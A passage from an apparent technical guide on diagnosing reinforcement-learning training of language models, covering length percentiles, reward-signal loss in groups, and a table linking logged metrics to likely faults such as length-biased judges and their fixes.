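Length percentiles are more informative than the mean, because a few responses at the token limit can raise the mean a lot. It is enough to track the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles separately for correct and wrong answers, along with the share of responses that hit the limit.

The share of groups without signal only counts groups in which every reward is equal. For right-or-wrong rewards, Bay and Yearick show that the group's standard deviation measures the size of the signal. In groups of eight, it is 0.5 with four correct answers, 0.33 with seven and 0 with eight. The average standard deviation therefore starts to fall before most groups have lost their signal.

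In the last column, "experiment" means that training runs showed the pattern or the effect of the change, and "derivation" means that it follows from the formulas.

| Log at each step | Pattern | Likely fault | First change | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length percentiles, correct and wrong | Wrong answers grow after the reward levels off | Loss divides by each response's length | Divide by a constant | Both |
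| Length percentiles, all responses | All rise while the relative length score averages zero | Comparison hides absolute length | Add an absolute length limit | Derivation |
| Mean length of correct minus wrong answers | Positive, and accuracy rises where answers grow | None, the task needs more reasoning | Leave the reward alone | Derivation |
| Share of groups without signal | Rises because every response beats the reference | Reference is too weak | Use a stronger reference | Mostly derivation |
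| Advantage of correct answers by length | Negative for the longer ones | Length term is too large | Lower its weight, and don't divide by the group's standard deviation | Mostly derivation |
| Win rate by length difference | Rises overall but not at equal length | Judge prefers length | Correct or replace the judge | Experiment |
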